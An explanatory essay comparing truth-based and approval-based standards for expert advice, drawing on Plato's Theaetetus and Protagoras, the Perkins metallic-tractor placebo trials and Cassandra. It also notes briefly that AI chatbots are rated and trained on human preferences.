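# Whether Expert Advice Needs a Standard of Truth Beyond How It Seems to the Recipient

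## Truth, approval and trust as standards for advice

Expert advice is guidance that people take from someone because that person knows, or seems to know, more about the subject. Patients take it from doctors, governments from epidemiologists and, increasingly, the public from AI chatbots. Philosophers have argued since the fifth century BC about what makes such advice good. Under the truth standard, advice is good when its claims are correct and its predictions come true, whatever the recipient thinks of it. Under the approval standard, it is good to the extent that it seems good to the recipient. The two standards often give the same result, so the argument is about the cases where they differ.

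### Two advisers

Suppose two advisers each see 100 clients, who ask one question each. Adviser A gives the right answer in 90 cases and satisfies 60 clients. Adviser B gives the right answer in 60 cases and satisfies 90 clients. Which is the better expert?

A gave right answers to 90 of 100 clients and satisfied 60, so between 50 and 60 clients got a right answer and liked it. B gave right answers to 60 of 100 clients and satisfied 90, so the same bounds apply.

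| | Adviser A | Adviser B |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer, satisfied client | 50–60 | 50–60 |
| Right answer, dissatisfied client | 30–40 | 0–10 |
| Wrong answer, satisfied client | 0–10 | 30–40 |
| Wrong answer, dissatisfied client | 0–10 | 0–10 |

So the difference between A and B is that 30 to 40 people left A unhappy with a correct answer, while 30 to 40 left B pleased with a wrong one.

Anyone who picks A has to hold that some answers were right whether or not the client thought so, and that at least 30 of B's clients are mistaken about what they received. This view also implies that an excellent expert might have no satisfied clients. Its defenders still have to explain how anyone knows that A's 90 right answers are right.

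Picking B avoids that obligation, because clients can report their own satisfaction, but it creates other problems. B could become an even better expert by improving his manner without learning anything. If a client is delighted with a builder's advice on Monday and furious on Friday, when the roof leaks, then either the quality of Monday's advice has changed or B's defender must say which day's reaction counts. It is also unclear what the count of B's 60 "right" answers measures, unless it measures someone else's opinions.

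A compromise is to judge advisers by what their clients do. If people act only on advice that satisfies them, then between 50 and 60 of each adviser's clients act on a right answer, but at most 10 of A's clients act on a wrong one, compared with at least 30 of B's. This measure favours A, and it still takes satisfaction into account because satisfaction affects whether people act on the advice. But A's advantage depends on wrong answers doing harm when people act on them, and it mostly disappears if the wrong answer is a useless but painless remedy.

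### Four questions

"Which is the better expert?" runs several questions together, and two people who disagree about A and B may simply be answering different ones.

Miranda Vilchis (2025), in *Expertise Explained*, asks whether expertise is as real as trees and mountains or something that a society creates. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, separates objective experts, who have superior knowledge of a domain, from reputational experts, whom people widely believe, rightly or wrongly, to have such knowledge. If a reputation for expertise is a belief that someone has superior knowledge, then we have to explain superior knowledge before we can explain the reputation. Defenders of a reputational account reject that order because they hold that being regarded as an expert is at least part of being one.

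How a novice can recognise an expert is a separate question from what an expert is, and Eder and Brössel treat it as such in *Experts*. A novice is a person who cannot directly judge the content of expert claims in a domain, and so has to rely on indirect signs. Eder and Brössel report that philosophers generally assume no criterion identifies experts with certainty. Even if novices can go only by reputation, it does not follow that expertise consists in reputation.

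Expert authority is the standing by which an expert's word gives others reason to believe or act. Giubilini, Gur-Arie and Jamrozik (2023), in *Expertise, disagreement, and trust in vaccine science and policy*, define it as the extent to which people trust experts to provide reliable information in their field. Watson (2025), in *Expert Authority and Objectivity*, replies that authority concerns what people ought to believe, and that someone with a better view of a thing has more authority to describe it, even if nobody accepts the description. The philosopher Linda Zagzebski's account involves both the recipient's judgement and truth. As Croce summarises it in *Expert-Oriented Abilities vs. Novice-Oriented Abilities*, laypersons may rationally believe on authority when they conscientiously judge that the authority is likelier than they are to form true beliefs and avoid false ones.

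By the truth standard, a single piece of advice is good only if it is correct, however reliable the adviser is. Reliability is the share of an adviser's judgements in a domain that are correct, including those the adviser would give on new questions. A client who receives one of A's ten wrong answers has therefore received bad advice, even though A is the more reliable adviser. *Expert Authority and Its Assessment* (2025) draws a similar distinction between expertise, which covers a domain broadly, and a person's authority on a particular question, which depends on how well founded that person's belief about the question is.

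These questions need not all have the same answer. One could consistently hold that knowledge makes someone an expert, that novices do best to go by credentials, that authority requires trust, and that each piece of advice should be scored by its outcomes.

### Reliable or not, trusted or not

Reliability and trust can combine in four ways, and it is the mixed cases that divide the truth standard from the approval standard.

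The ordinary good doctor is both reliable and trusted. Eder and Brössel note that one can check a doctor's diagnosis and treatment by the patient's condition afterwards. When both prove sound, the patient was right to trust the doctor.

Cassandra, the Trojan prophetess of Greek myth, is reliable but disbelieved. In Aeschylus's *Agamemnon* (trans. Herbert Weir Smyth, 1926), she tells a chorus of Argive elders that after she broke a promise to the god Apollo, she "could persuade no one of anything", although she had foretold all her countrymen's disasters. Watson concludes that she "was no less correct for not being believed". He does not blame her contemporaries for disbelieving her, just as he would not blame a barbecue guest who ignores a neighbour's medical remarks without knowing that the neighbour is a physician.

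The proverb leaves out part of the scene in Aeschylus. Before Cassandra explains the curse, she describes old crimes in the royal house of Argos, which she has no ordinary way of knowing about, and challenges the elders to confirm that she has them right. They marvel that a foreigner can speak as if she had been present, and they tell her that her prophecies seem true enough to them. In effect she has offered them a track record of judgements that they can check against what they know. But they cannot make out where her words about the future lead.

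Elisha Perkins, a Connecticut country doctor, was trusted without being reliable. From about 1795 he treated pain by drawing two pointed metal rods, which he called tractors, across the skin, supposedly to remove a noxious electrical fluid. Nesbit (2026), in *Elisha Perkins and his metallic tractors*, recounts that the Connecticut Medical Society expelled him in 1797 and that this made little difference. Perkins claimed 5,000 cures, certified by eight professors, forty physicians and thirty clergymen. George Washington bought a set. Perkins's son sold the rods in London at five guineas a pair, and twelve surgeons at a Copenhagen hospital supported the device.

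John Haygarth's 1800 pamphlet *Of the Imagination, as a Cause and as a Cure of Disorders* describes the test that discredited the claim. On 7 January 1799, Haygarth and his colleagues at the hospital in Bath drew wooden rods painted to look like metal over the joints of five patients with chronic rheumatism. Four said that their pain eased, and one was very pleased to show how much better he could walk. The next day, the genuine metal tractors relieved the same patients about as much. Richard Smith repeated the trial at the Bristol Infirmary and had similar success with lead, mahogany, bits of tobacco pipe, and iron nails covered in sealing wax. One of his patients, who had been unable to lift his hand from his knee, recovered enough to carry coals.

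Five patients, with no untreated group for comparison, cannot show that any rod eased symptoms. But their reports did not distinguish Perkins's metal rods from painted wood. As far as anyone can tell, the patients were not lying. They felt better, and if Perkins had promised only that they would say so, he would have been right. The test overturned his claim that the metal caused the improvement, and with it any reason to spend five guineas on metal. Perkins fared worse with yellow fever, a deadly disease. During the 1799 epidemic, he took a remedy of vinegar and muriate of soda to New York. It failed, and he caught the fever and died within days.

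Perkins's case also raises the question of whose regard counts if reputation makes someone an expert. His own medical society expelled him, while surgeons in Copenhagen vouched for him. In *Expertise and Society*, Watson sees this as the problem with making reputation the deciding factor, because competing groups can each create their own experts without any objective criterion. Eder and Brössel add that if reputation makes someone an expert, calling a celebrated healer a fake seems to be a contradiction.

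The last case is the ignored crank, who is neither reliable nor trusted. An example is a man who sends mathematics departments his method for squaring the circle with ruler and compass, which Ferdinand von Lindemann proved impossible in 1882. To a novice, the crank may look just like Cassandra, since both complain that nobody listens, and the good doctor may look just like Perkins. The doctor belongs with Cassandra by the truth standard and with Perkins by the approval standard.

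### Three senses of "how it seems"

The approval standard is less definite than it sounds, because a recipient's opinion of advice can change over time. Smith's first patient in Bristol, Robert Thomas, had six minutes of treatment with lead rods and felt only warmth on the skin. Smith feared that the experiment had failed. The next day, Thomas reported that he had improved so much that he could raise his hand. His rating of the treatment would have been poor on the spot and excellent a day later.

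In practice the earlier judgement often matters more. Giubilini and colleagues point out that although people can sometimes test an expert's predictions against events, they usually rely on the expert before they know whether the predictions were right. The earlier and later judgements can also conflict. An expert who makes confident claims about a new vaccine's safety while data on rare side effects are still coming in may gain trust in the short term, but lose it if the vaccine turns out to be less safe than claimed.

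"How it seems" can also mean how the advice would seem to a recipient who knew the relevant facts. Haygarth's patients did not know them. He insisted on keeping the false rods secret, and he warned that anyone repeating the trial should tell patients about the tractors' wonderful cures during the process, or it would not work as well. We can know how Thomas's arm felt without knowing what he would have said after learning that his remedy was at one point a pair of nails. Watson gives the informed recipient a good deal of weight. He thinks that once the evidence for an expert is accessible to the public, and the public has taken it in, it is epistemically irresponsible not to trust that expert. He also thinks that once evidence of fraud comes to light, people should stop treating the fraud's word as authoritative, however honest and humble he still seems to them.

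This last version of approval is much closer to the truth standard than the others are. It may not be an approval standard at all, since nobody can say what an informed recipient knows without first saying what is true. But the two standards still differ. Watson imagines a surgeon who correctly tells a patient that an operation is likely to reduce chronic pain, but recovery would keep the patient from seeing their grandchildren for six months. The patient can accept every medical claim and still reasonably turn down the recommendation.

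### Ratings as evidence and ratings as the definition

Someone who holds the truth standard can still value clients' opinions. A client's satisfaction may be a sign of good advice, as a fever is a sign of infection, but it can mislead because it isn't what makes the advice good. If satisfying patients were all it took to make a remedy good, Haygarth's wooden rods would have exposed nothing and would simply have been a second good remedy.

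The totals of right answers and satisfied clients are not enough to determine how well satisfaction indicates a right answer, because they do not show how many clients had both. Suppose that number is 60 for each adviser, the maximum possible. Then all 60 of A's satisfied clients had right answers, as did 30 of the 40 dissatisfied ones. For B, 60 of the 90 satisfied clients had right answers, and none of the 10 dissatisfied ones did. In this case, satisfaction is evidence of a right answer within each practice, but ranking the two advisers by their share of satisfied clients still puts the less reliable one first.

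If the number is instead at its minimum of 50, then 50 of A's 60 satisfied clients had right answers, and so did all 40 of the dissatisfied. Among A's clients, dissatisfaction is now a better sign of a right answer than satisfaction. The headline figures are the same as before, and nobody could tell the two situations apart without checking the answers against something other than the clients' opinions.

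AI advice can be measured by user ratings or against ground truth. A user rating records a recipient's judgement of an answer as a score, a thumbs-up, or a choice between two answers. Ground truth is an answer or outcome that does not depend on the advice or on what the recipient thinks of it, such as the solution to an equation or the next day's weather. Developers use people's ratings to compare chatbots. They also use them to train chatbots through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which rewards answers that score highly on a model of human preferences.

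Most positions in the dispute come from four views. Protagoras, a Greek teacher of the fifth century BC, held that whatever seems so to a person is so for that person. This is known as the measure doctrine. He thought an expert was someone who could make things seem better. Plato replied that expertise requires knowledge, which some people have and others lack. Goldman and other modern defenders of the truth-based account, or veritism, define experts by their true beliefs, their avoidance of error and their skill in answering new questions. Giubilini and colleagues hold that nobody can be an expert on matters affecting the public's interests without being trusted as one.

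## Protagoras: expertise as making things seem better

Protagoras of Abdera was the most famous of the sophists, travelling teachers who charged for lessons in public speaking and the conduct of affairs. Only fragments of his writing survive, and the fullest account of his views is in the *Theaetetus* (trans. Harold North Fowler, 1921), a dialogue by his opponent Plato. It is set in 399 BC, after Protagoras's death. The young mathematician Theaetetus proposes that knowledge is perception, and Socrates replies that Protagoras said the same thing in another way when he wrote that man is the measure of all things, of what is and of what is not.

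Socrates takes this to mean that things are, for each person, as they appear to that person. His example is a wind that makes one person feel cold and another not. We could say that the wind in itself either is or is not cold, so one of them must be wrong. Protagoras would say that it is cold for the one who feels cold and not for the other. On this view they contradict each other no more than if one had said "I'm hungry" and the other "I'm not". A thermometer would not settle the matter, because they could agree about the temperature of the air and still differ over whether the wind is cold.

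Protagoras, as Plato presents him, applies the measure doctrine to opinions as well as sensations. He holds that every opinion is true for the person who has it, and that whatever a city thinks right is right for that city as long as it thinks so. *Plato, Protagoras, and Predictions* (Keeling, 2020) calls these claims personal and cultural relativism. Personal relativism makes it hard to compare the two advisers who each saw 100 clients. If an answer is true for any client who believes it, nobody can count A's 90 right answers or B's 60 without asking whom they were right for, though we can still count how many clients each adviser satisfied.

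### Why pay a teacher?

Socrates says he likes the doctrine but is amazed by how Protagoras began his book. He says Protagoras could just as well have written that a pig or a dog-faced baboon is the measure of all things, since they have sensations too. He adds that Protagoras was, by his own account, no wiser than a tadpole, yet people honoured him like a god for his wisdom.

After the joke, Plato has Socrates argue that if each person's opinions are true for that person, nobody else can judge that person's condition better or has a better right to examine whether those opinions are true. Socrates asks why, in that case, Protagoras was fit to teach others and be well paid for it. Socrates adds that his own work would be equally pointless, because he spends his time testing other people's opinions and would never find a false one.

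Keeling points out that this reasoning assumes wisdom is knowledge. Socrates moves from the claim that nobody knows more than anyone else to the claim that nobody is wiser, but Protagoras can reply that wisdom is something other than knowledge.

### The defence

Socrates then makes that reply himself, speaking as Protagoras, who is dead. Food that tastes bitter to a sick man tastes the opposite to a healthy one. Neither is mistaken about the taste, so a doctor should not call the patient ignorant. But the healthy condition is better, and the doctor can use drugs to bring the patient into it. The food will then seem pleasant to him, and for him it will be pleasant, so the doctor will have improved his condition without correcting any error.

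Protagoras says that a sophist uses words as a doctor uses drugs, to improve a person's condition. Someone whose soul is in a bad condition has bad thoughts, and when speeches improve that condition, better thoughts follow. He denies that any teacher has ever led a pupil from false thoughts to true ones, because people can think only what they experience, and what they experience is always true for them. Plato has him call the new thoughts "better than the others, but in no wise truer".

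Likewise, whatever laws a city believes to be just are just for that city as long as it believes this. A wise orator persuades the city to regard beneficial things as just instead of harmful ones, and the beneficial things then become just for it. Keeling notes that the sophist thus both improves individuals with his own speeches and trains the orators who will advise cities. Protagoras can therefore hold that some people are wiser than others even though nobody thinks falsely, and that a teacher who can produce such changes has earned his high fees.

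By this test, Elisha Perkins would have some claim to be an expert on pain, since many of his patients felt better after the metal rods. Haygarth's painted wood would then show only that a cheaper tool could produce the same improvement. The yellow fever remedy would still count against Perkins, because it did not work even in this sense.

### The case for the view

Much expert work aims to change how things seem. Someone who treats chronic pain tries to make it hurt less, and doesn't need to show that the patient was wrong about how much it hurt before. If a cook makes a dull dish taste good to the people eating it, it would be odd to ask whether it is also good in some way they can't taste. In such cases, Protagoras can explain what the expert contributes without claiming that the expert knows a truth the recipient doesn't.

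Protagoras can also explain how there can be political experts when cities disagree about justice. His orator doesn't claim to see what justice really is, so he doesn't have to explain why so many other cities have missed it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on Protagoras reports that his view of justice as convention seems to offer a theoretical foundation for direct democracy. If whatever the citizens hold to be just is just for them, no king or priest can overrule them by appealing to a higher truth, but they still have a reason to listen to good speakers.

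Protagoras's account also ties expertise to benefit. A physician who can name every disease but can't relieve any of them knows a great deal, but on this account he isn't an expert until he can help someone. Someone who defines expertise by true belief has to explain separately why it is worth paying for.

The view also differs from a reputational account, although both give weight to how things seem. Protagoras judges a doctor by how things seem to the patient after treatment, and the patient may have no opinion of the doctor. Whether a healer is wise in his sense depends on whether patients improve, not on whether the healer is famous. Pleasing a crowd is not enough to make someone an expert either. The ability to improve people's condition is rare, and someone who claims to have it can fail.

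### Payment by the pupil's own valuation

Protagoras seems to have run his business in a similar way. In Plato's *Protagoras* (trans. W.R.M. Lamb, 1924), set about a generation earlier, he claims to be better than anyone else at helping people to become good, and says his pupils themselves admit that his teaching is worth more than his fee. A pupil who has finished his lessons can either pay the sum Protagoras asks or go to a temple, state on oath what he thinks the lessons were worth, and pay that.

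Aristotle reports a slightly different story as hearsay in the *Nicomachean Ethics*. In it, Protagoras let learners assess the value of whatever he taught them and accepted that amount. Aristotle mentions no asking price or oath. He tells the story while considering whether the giver or the receiver should set the worth of a service, and he remarks that some people prefer a fixed reward.

Suppose, with invented figures, that Protagoras asks for 100 drachmas. A pupil who thinks the lessons were worth 150 pays 100, while one who thinks they were worth 40 swears to that amount and pays it. Protagoras gains nothing extra from the first pupil's higher valuation but loses 60 drachmas on the second. A teacher who expected many disappointed pupils would be foolish to offer these terms, so the rule is some evidence that Protagoras expected to satisfy his pupils, but much weaker evidence that they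 became good.

The oath discourages pupils from saving money by understating what they think the lessons are worth. Duque (2022), in *Two Portraits of Protagoras in Plato*, takes up the philosopher Timothy Chappell's point that the oath implies pupils can make false claims about what seems true to them. Duque counts this as a sign that Protagoras believed in falsehood after all, but it shows only that he thought people could lie. A pupil who privately values the lessons at 100 and swears to 40 has misreported his opinion. This is consistent with the measure doctrine, on which opinions are true for those who hold them, whether or not they report them honestly. The rule allows no appeal against an honest pupil who undervalues what he has learned, and someone who held the measure doctrine would see no need for one.

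Evans uses the fee rule to argue that Protagoras can consistently say a person would be better off with a different belief without claiming that anything is absolutely true. For Evans, it is enough if the pupil agrees. Keeling accepts this argument as far as it goes, but thinks Plato's later argument about predictions defeats it.

The rule has two weaknesses as a measure of teaching. First, the pupil swears to the value of the lessons after they have changed him, so he judges them with a mind that Protagoras helped to form. A young man who came to learn how to run a household and left caring only about winning in court might swear to a very high figure, even though he might have paid to avoid the lessons had he known beforehand how they would change him. Second, only the pupil's judgment counts. If he uses his training to talk juries into bad verdicts, he may feel that he got excellent value,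 but the people who lose those cases have no say in the fee.

### Who decides what is better?

Protagoras's defence depends on the word "better", which he never defines. This hardly matters in the case of the sick man, because he and the doctor both want the bitter taste gone. It matters more in the case of the city, where the citizens think their harmful laws are just before the orator speaks and think their beneficial laws are just afterwards. They may approve of their laws equally at both times. If their approval were the only measure, the orator would have achieved nothing, so Protagoras needs some other way to rank the two conditions.

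Keeling reports that the classicist A. T. Cole finds two lines of thought in the defence. In the subjectivist line, the doctor replaces what the patient finds unpleasant with what the patient finds good, and the patient decides whether that is an improvement. In the utilitarian line, the orator's advice has to do the city real good, whether or not the citizens see it that way. Cole argues that only the subjectivist line is consistent with the measure doctrine and that it alone was Protagoras's own. Myles Burnyeat, who also wrote on the dialogue, agrees about the doctor and the orator, but adds that the defence's further example of farmers, who give sickly plants healthier sensations, does not clearly support either line. Keeling thinks the passage leaves the general question open, though the orator, at least, seems to be judged by an objective standard.

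If the recipient decides what counts as better, Protagoras can keep his whole doctrine. But he has little to say against an orator who talks a city into a ruinous war, as long as the citizens remain enthusiastic. He could appeal to what they will think when the war is lost, but he would have to explain why that opinion should count for more than the one they have now.

If benefit is an objective fact, Protagoras can say that the orator advised the city badly. But then the citizens were wrong to think the war would benefit them, so at least one opinion was false, and a good adviser needs to get such things right. This restores the standard of truth for the matters on which people most want advice. Later in the dialogue, Socrates restricts the doctrine along these lines.

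The phrase "better for him" can obscure the difference between what is good for someone and what seems good to him. Duque points to a speech in the *Protagoras* about things that are good for some creatures and bad for others. Protagoras says that olive oil is terrible for plants and for the hair of every animal except humans. It is good for the outside of the human body but bad for the inside, so doctors let sick patients have only a trace of it in their food. These examples show that benefit is relative, but they don't make it a matter of opinion, since a patient who is convinced that oil agrees with him may still be harmed by it. Duque remarks that Protagoras uses relativity to context to support relativity to opinion, but one could accept the examples and still think that people are often wrong about what is good for them.

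### Whether the defence is Protagoras's own

Many scholars, including Cole, Burnyeat and Gregory Vlastos, doubt that the historical Protagoras held the view of wisdom in the defence, because it seems to conflict with the measure doctrine. F. M. Cornford and W. K. C. Guthrie disagree. Guthrie grants that Protagoras did not write the speech but thinks it is probably faithful to the sense of what he taught. Keeling stays neutral, and observes that Protagoras may not have noticed the inconsistency or may not have minded it. That seems a fair reply, since many philosophers have held inconsistent views.

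Duque thinks that Socrates deliberately caricatures Protagoras in the *Theaetetus* to put the young Theaetetus off a theory that would make teaching impossible. In the *Protagoras*, the sophist says that poets can get things wrong, accuses the poet Simonides of contradicting himself, and agrees that ignorance means having false beliefs about important matters. He also regularly uses the word for "man" to mean humankind, which suggests that "man is the measure" may never have been about each individual separately. Lee (2012), in *A Study on Protagorean Objectivism*, likewise treats the radical relativism as Plato's interpretation. The two dialogues do differ, but Plato wrote both, so the contrast cannot show which portrait is closer to the historical Protagoras.

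Plato's Socrates is himself unsure about speaking for Protagoras. He worries that he and his companions have no authority to agree on Protagoras's behalf that some people are wiser than others about what is better and worse, when he returns to that claim. Later he imagines Protagoras sticking his head out of the ground, proving them all fools, and running off before anyone can answer.

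## Plato's arguments against Protagoras in the Theaetetus

To address his doubts about speaking for the dead Protagoras, Socrates returns to Protagoras's own thesis, the measure doctrine. Theodorus, an older mathematician and a friend of Protagoras, now has to answer the questions in place of the young Theaetetus. Theodorus complains that Socrates is like Antaeus, the giant who made every passer-by wrestle with him.

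Plato then gives Socrates two arguments that matter for expert advice. Socrates first applies the measure doctrine to itself, and later asks whether people are the measure of what will happen to them.

### The self-refutation argument

Socrates starts by claiming that everyone believes he is wiser than others in some respects and less wise in others. In war, in sickness and at sea, frightened people look on whoever is in charge as a god and expect to be saved, although the person in charge surpasses them only in knowledge. Many people look for teachers and rulers, and many think they are fit to teach and rule. Socrates concludes that people believe wisdom and ignorance exist, and that they take wisdom to be true thinking and ignorance to be false opinion.

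This is awkward for Protagoras whatever he replies. If he says that opinions are sometimes false, he has given up his doctrine. If he says that they are always true, then the common opinion that some opinions are false must be true as well. In numbered steps, the full argument goes like this:

1. Every opinion is true. (This is how Socrates puts the measure doctrine at this point.)
2. Most people believe that some people know more than others and that some opinions are false. So they believe that the measure doctrine is false.
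3. By step 1, Protagoras must grant that their belief is true.
4. So he must grant that the measure doctrine is false.
5. His opponents don't grant that they are mistaken, and by step 1 he must accept that opinion of theirs too.
6. So everyone disputes the doctrine, including Protagoras, and it is true for nobody.

Socrates concludes that even Protagoras will have to admit that neither a dog nor the man in the street is the measure of anything he hasn't learned. Theodorus protests that they are pressing his friend too hard.

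Socrates also argues from the number of people who reject Protagoras's doctrine. If Protagoras believes it and most people don't, it is more false than true to the extent that disbelievers outnumber believers. Erginel (2009), in *Relativism and Self-Refutation in the Theaetetus*, sets this argument aside, as most commentators do. A relativist can admit, with little damage to his position, that it is false for more people than it is true for.

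Sextus Empiricus, a Sceptic who wrote more than five centuries after Plato, gave a short version of the argument: if every appearance is true, then it is also true that not every appearance is true, because it appears so to someone. Chappell (2006) remarks that this looks sound, but that most scholars deny it refutes the Protagoras of the *Theaetetus*.

### True only for them

Step 1 misstates Protagoras's view. He held that every opinion is true for the person who holds it, not that every opinion is simply true. In step 3, then, he has to grant only that the doctrine is false for his opponents. He can accept that and still hold that it is true for him, just as the same wind is cold for one person and not for another.

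Gregory Vlastos thought that Plato accidentally left out the qualifier and so spoiled his own argument. Erginel finds this hard to believe, since Plato states the doctrine with the qualifier shortly before and has taken great care to be fair to Protagoras. Myles Burnyeat also doubted it and tried to rescue the argument in *Protagoras and the self-refutation in Plato's Theaetetus* (1976). According to Erginel, Burnyeat argues that Protagoras still loses when the qualifier is restored.

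Burnyeat reads the measure doctrine as the claim that each person lives in a private world, in which whatever that person believes is so. Socrates believes that this claim is false, so by the doctrine it is false for him. Burnyeat infers that Socrates does not live in a world where whatever he believes is so. But then not everybody lives in such a world, and the doctrine is false for Protagoras as well.

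Gail Fine, who also studies ancient philosophy, and several others reply that this confuses what is true in someone's world with what is true of it. A man who dreams that he is awake is awake in the dream, but he is still dreaming. In the same way, it can be false in Socrates's world that people live in private worlds, even though he lives in one.

Fine defends Plato by arguing that nothing is missing from step 1. On her reading, Plato's Protagoras thinks that every opinion is true without qualification, and he avoids contradiction by holding that people who seem to disagree are talking about different private things, such as my wind and your wind. "True for Socrates" then means only "true in Socrates's opinion". MacFarlane (2024), in *Pinning Down Plato's Protagoras*, objects that this reduces some of Protagoras's boldest claims to the claim that whatever a man thinks, he thinks, which nobody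 would bother to propose or refute. He adds that Fine's Protagoras could escape Plato's argument too, by saying that the measure doctrine he believes differs from the one his critics reject. So whichever reading we adopt, we still have to explain why Plato did not let Protagoras treat disagreement about the doctrine as he treats disagreement about the wind, and MacFarlane offers no explanation of his own.

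Erginel thinks the argument succeeds, because Protagoras has to say whether his doctrine is true only for those who believe it. If it is, he has given nobody else a reason to believe it, and Socrates can agree that it is true for Protagoras without accepting it himself. Protagoras might reply that he isn't stating a fact and is only trying to change how things seem to his listeners, as his wise man does, but then he is not arguing with them.

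If instead the doctrine is true whatever anyone thinks, then man is not the measure of all things, because the doctrine itself is an exception. There are also many other exceptions, since it will be true, whatever anyone thinks, that the wind is cold for Socrates if and only if he believes it is cold, and the same goes for every other person and opinion. Protagoras will also have to say that the doctrine is both true outright and false for Socrates, which leaves it unclear what Protagoras means by "true".

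This seems right about a Protagoras who wants to convince people. It less clearly applies to one who doesn't mind being right only for himself, since he loses an audience without contradicting himself. Nobody in the dialogue takes that position. Theodorus agrees to each step on behalf of his friend Protagoras, and *Refutation and Relativism in Theaetetus 161-171* argues that Plato needs Theodorus as a speaker to disprove relativism.

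Even if the refutation fails, Socrates's opening observation is a problem for the approval standard. Passengers in a storm obey the captain because they think he knows something they don't. If we judge advice by how things seem to the people who receive it, we should also count their belief that advice can be wrong however good it seems. A defender of the standard can reply that he goes by his clients' satisfaction without sharing their beliefs about advice, but then he can't claim to leave everything to the client.

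### The restricted position

After the self-refutation argument, Socrates suggests a version of the doctrine that might be easier to defend. In this version, most things, such as hot, dry and sweet, are for each person as they appear to that person. Health is an exception, because not every woman, child or animal knows what is good for it and can cure itself. Here, if anywhere, one person is better than another.

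Plato has Socrates divide political questions in a similar way. Whatever a city thinks is honourable, just or pious and enacts into law is so for that city, and on these matters no citizen or city is wiser than any other. But Protagoras will admit that one adviser is better than another at saying which laws will benefit the city, and that one city's opinion about this can be truer than another's. He would not dare to claim that a law is certain to benefit a city because the city thought it would. Socrates later allows one exception as a joke, which is that a city can call its laws "advantageous" and be right about the name.

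The restricted position concedes much more than the earlier defence of Protagoras. In that defence, the doctor improved the sick man's condition without correcting any mistake. Under the restricted position, the doctor knows what is wholesome and the patient may be wrong about it. Keeling observes that wisdom on these subjects now requires true beliefs that other people lack.

Keeling also explains why a follower of Protagoras might retreat to this position. The self-refutation argument concerned people's beliefs about the measure doctrine, which are very different from sensations of heat and sweetness, so it is natural to defend the doctrine for perception. The restriction also removes a conflict in the original view. Suppose a religious dissident thinks a sacrifice impious and his city thinks it pious. If individuals and cities are both measures of piety, it is hard to say whether the sacrifice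 is pious for him. The difficulty disappears if only the city is the measure.

So far, though, Socrates has argued for the exceptions mainly by saying that nobody would dare to deny them. After a long digression comparing philosophers with courtroom speakers, he gives an argument about predictions that also applies to judgments about what is hot or sweet.

### The argument from predictions

A city makes laws to benefit itself and, Theodorus agrees, often fails. Plato has Socrates point out that benefit belongs to the larger class of future things, because people make laws to be useful later. Socrates then asks Protagoras whether a man has within himself the standard for judging anything in that class, even if he has it for what is white, heavy or light to him now. If the man thinks that something will happen to him, Socrates asks, does it happen?

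Suppose a man without medical training thinks he is about to have a fever, and a physician thinks he isn't. Events may prove only one of them right, or they may prove both right, with the man becoming feverish for himself but not for the physician. Theodorus calls the second possibility ridiculous.

Socrates next says that a grape grower's opinion about whether a wine will be sweet or dry is worth more than a lyre-player's. A musician can judge better than a gymnastics teacher what will sound in tune, even to the gymnastics teacher. While a banquet is still cooking, the cook can judge better than an untrained guest how much the guest will enjoy it. Socrates says he isn't disputing what is pleasant to the guest now or was in the past.

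Socrates's last example is Protagoras's own trade. He asks whether Protagoras could tell beforehand, better than someone with no training, which speeches would persuade each of us in a law court. Theodorus says that Protagoras used to insist he was better at this than anyone. Socrates replies that nobody would have paid him high fees unless he had convinced his pupils that no one, not even a prophet, could judge better than he what was going to be and seem. Keeling follows a different reading of the manuscripts, on which nobody would have paid Protagoras if he had told his pupils that each person is the best judge of his own future. The point is much the same on either reading. If every juror were always right about what would persuade him, Protagoras would have no justification for training people to address juries.

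With the steps that Keeling supplies, the argument runs as follows:

1. An expert is someone who can improve how things seem to other people. (This is Protagoras's own account.)
2. To do this other than by luck, the expert must be able to predict how things will seem to them.
3. The people he advises sometimes make the opposite prediction about their own experience.
4. When the expert's prediction comes true, theirs was false.
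5. So if there are experts, people sometimes have false beliefs about how things will seem to themselves.

Socrates concludes that one man is wiser than another, that the wise man is the measure, and that he himself, who knows nothing, is not obliged to be a measure. Theodorus thinks this argument does the most damage to Protagoras' doctrine. Keeling reports that many modern readers agree, including David Sedley, who calls it the "decisive knockout blow against Protagoras".

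One might doubt step 2, since a good masseur may find the sore place by feel without forecasting anything. But if his client was sure the massage would hurt and it soothes him, the client was wrong about his own future experience, whatever the masseur expected. The client's failed prediction is what undermines the doctrine. The expert's prediction matters because without it we would have no reason to consult him before deciding what to do.

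### Why the words "for him" don't help

Protagoras could answer disagreements about the wind by adding "for him", and it isn't obvious why he can't do the same with the fever. Plato raises this possibility, has Theodorus laugh at it, and then omits "for him" from the later examples without comment. Keeling explains why Protagoras can't give this answer by working through the wine example with "for him" included.

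A customer believes that a certain wine will taste dry to him tomorrow. A vintner believes that it will taste sweet to the customer, which he would prefer. By Protagoras's doctrine, each belief is true for the person who holds it, so the two don't conflict and neither is false. The next day, it is true for the customer that the wine tastes dry to him, so the vintner has succeeded only for herself. Protagoras says that an expert makes things better for the other person, so by his account she is not an expert.

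Keeling thinks it is arbitrary to suppose that the vintner's belief could be enough to make the wine taste sweet to the customer, because nothing explains why her belief should determine how the wine tastes to him when his own belief doesn't. It is also unclear what would happen if another vintner agreed with the customer. Even if the vintner's belief did make the wine taste sweet to him, his own prediction would turn out false for him.

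The expert might instead persuade her client that the wine will taste sweet, and because he believes it, it does. But then his earlier belief about how it would taste was false, whereas on Protagoras's doctrine all of a person's beliefs about his future experiences are true, including those he has since abandoned. She could improve his wine without anyone having been mistaken only if he had no opinion to begin with. Some clients have no expectations, but Protagoras can't assume that they all lack them.

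A more radical reply uses the theory, which Plato associates with Heraclitus, that everything is always changing. If nobody stays the same person from one day to the next, the customer who predicts on Monday how a wine will taste to him is a different person from the customer who drinks it on Tuesday, so Tuesday's taste can't show that Monday's customer was wrong about himself. Burnyeat raised this possibility without endorsing it. Keeling answers that it rules out expertise too, since a vintner can't predict how a wine will taste to a customer who won't exist when the bottle is opened. Claiming that each person's experiences are inaccessible to everyone else doesn't help either, for a similar reason: a vintner with no access to her customers' tastes couldn't forecast them.

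Protagoras might also object that Socrates has tacitly assumed an objective idea of benefit. Keeling replies that the argument works even if the customer alone decides whether sweet wine is better than dry. The vintner only has to produce a taste that the customer will prefer. But to do this reliably, she needs opinions that are better in another sense, because they are more likely to prove correct.

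Protagoras could escape the argument by no longer claiming that anyone is an expert. He could then hold that every prediction is true for the person who makes it, but he would lose his fees and his reputation. Keeling accepts this, and says the argument shows only that Protagoras cannot combine this kind of relativism with expertise, so it is not a final refutation of relativism. But most people who want a standard for advice can't respond this way, because they also think that some doctors are better than others.

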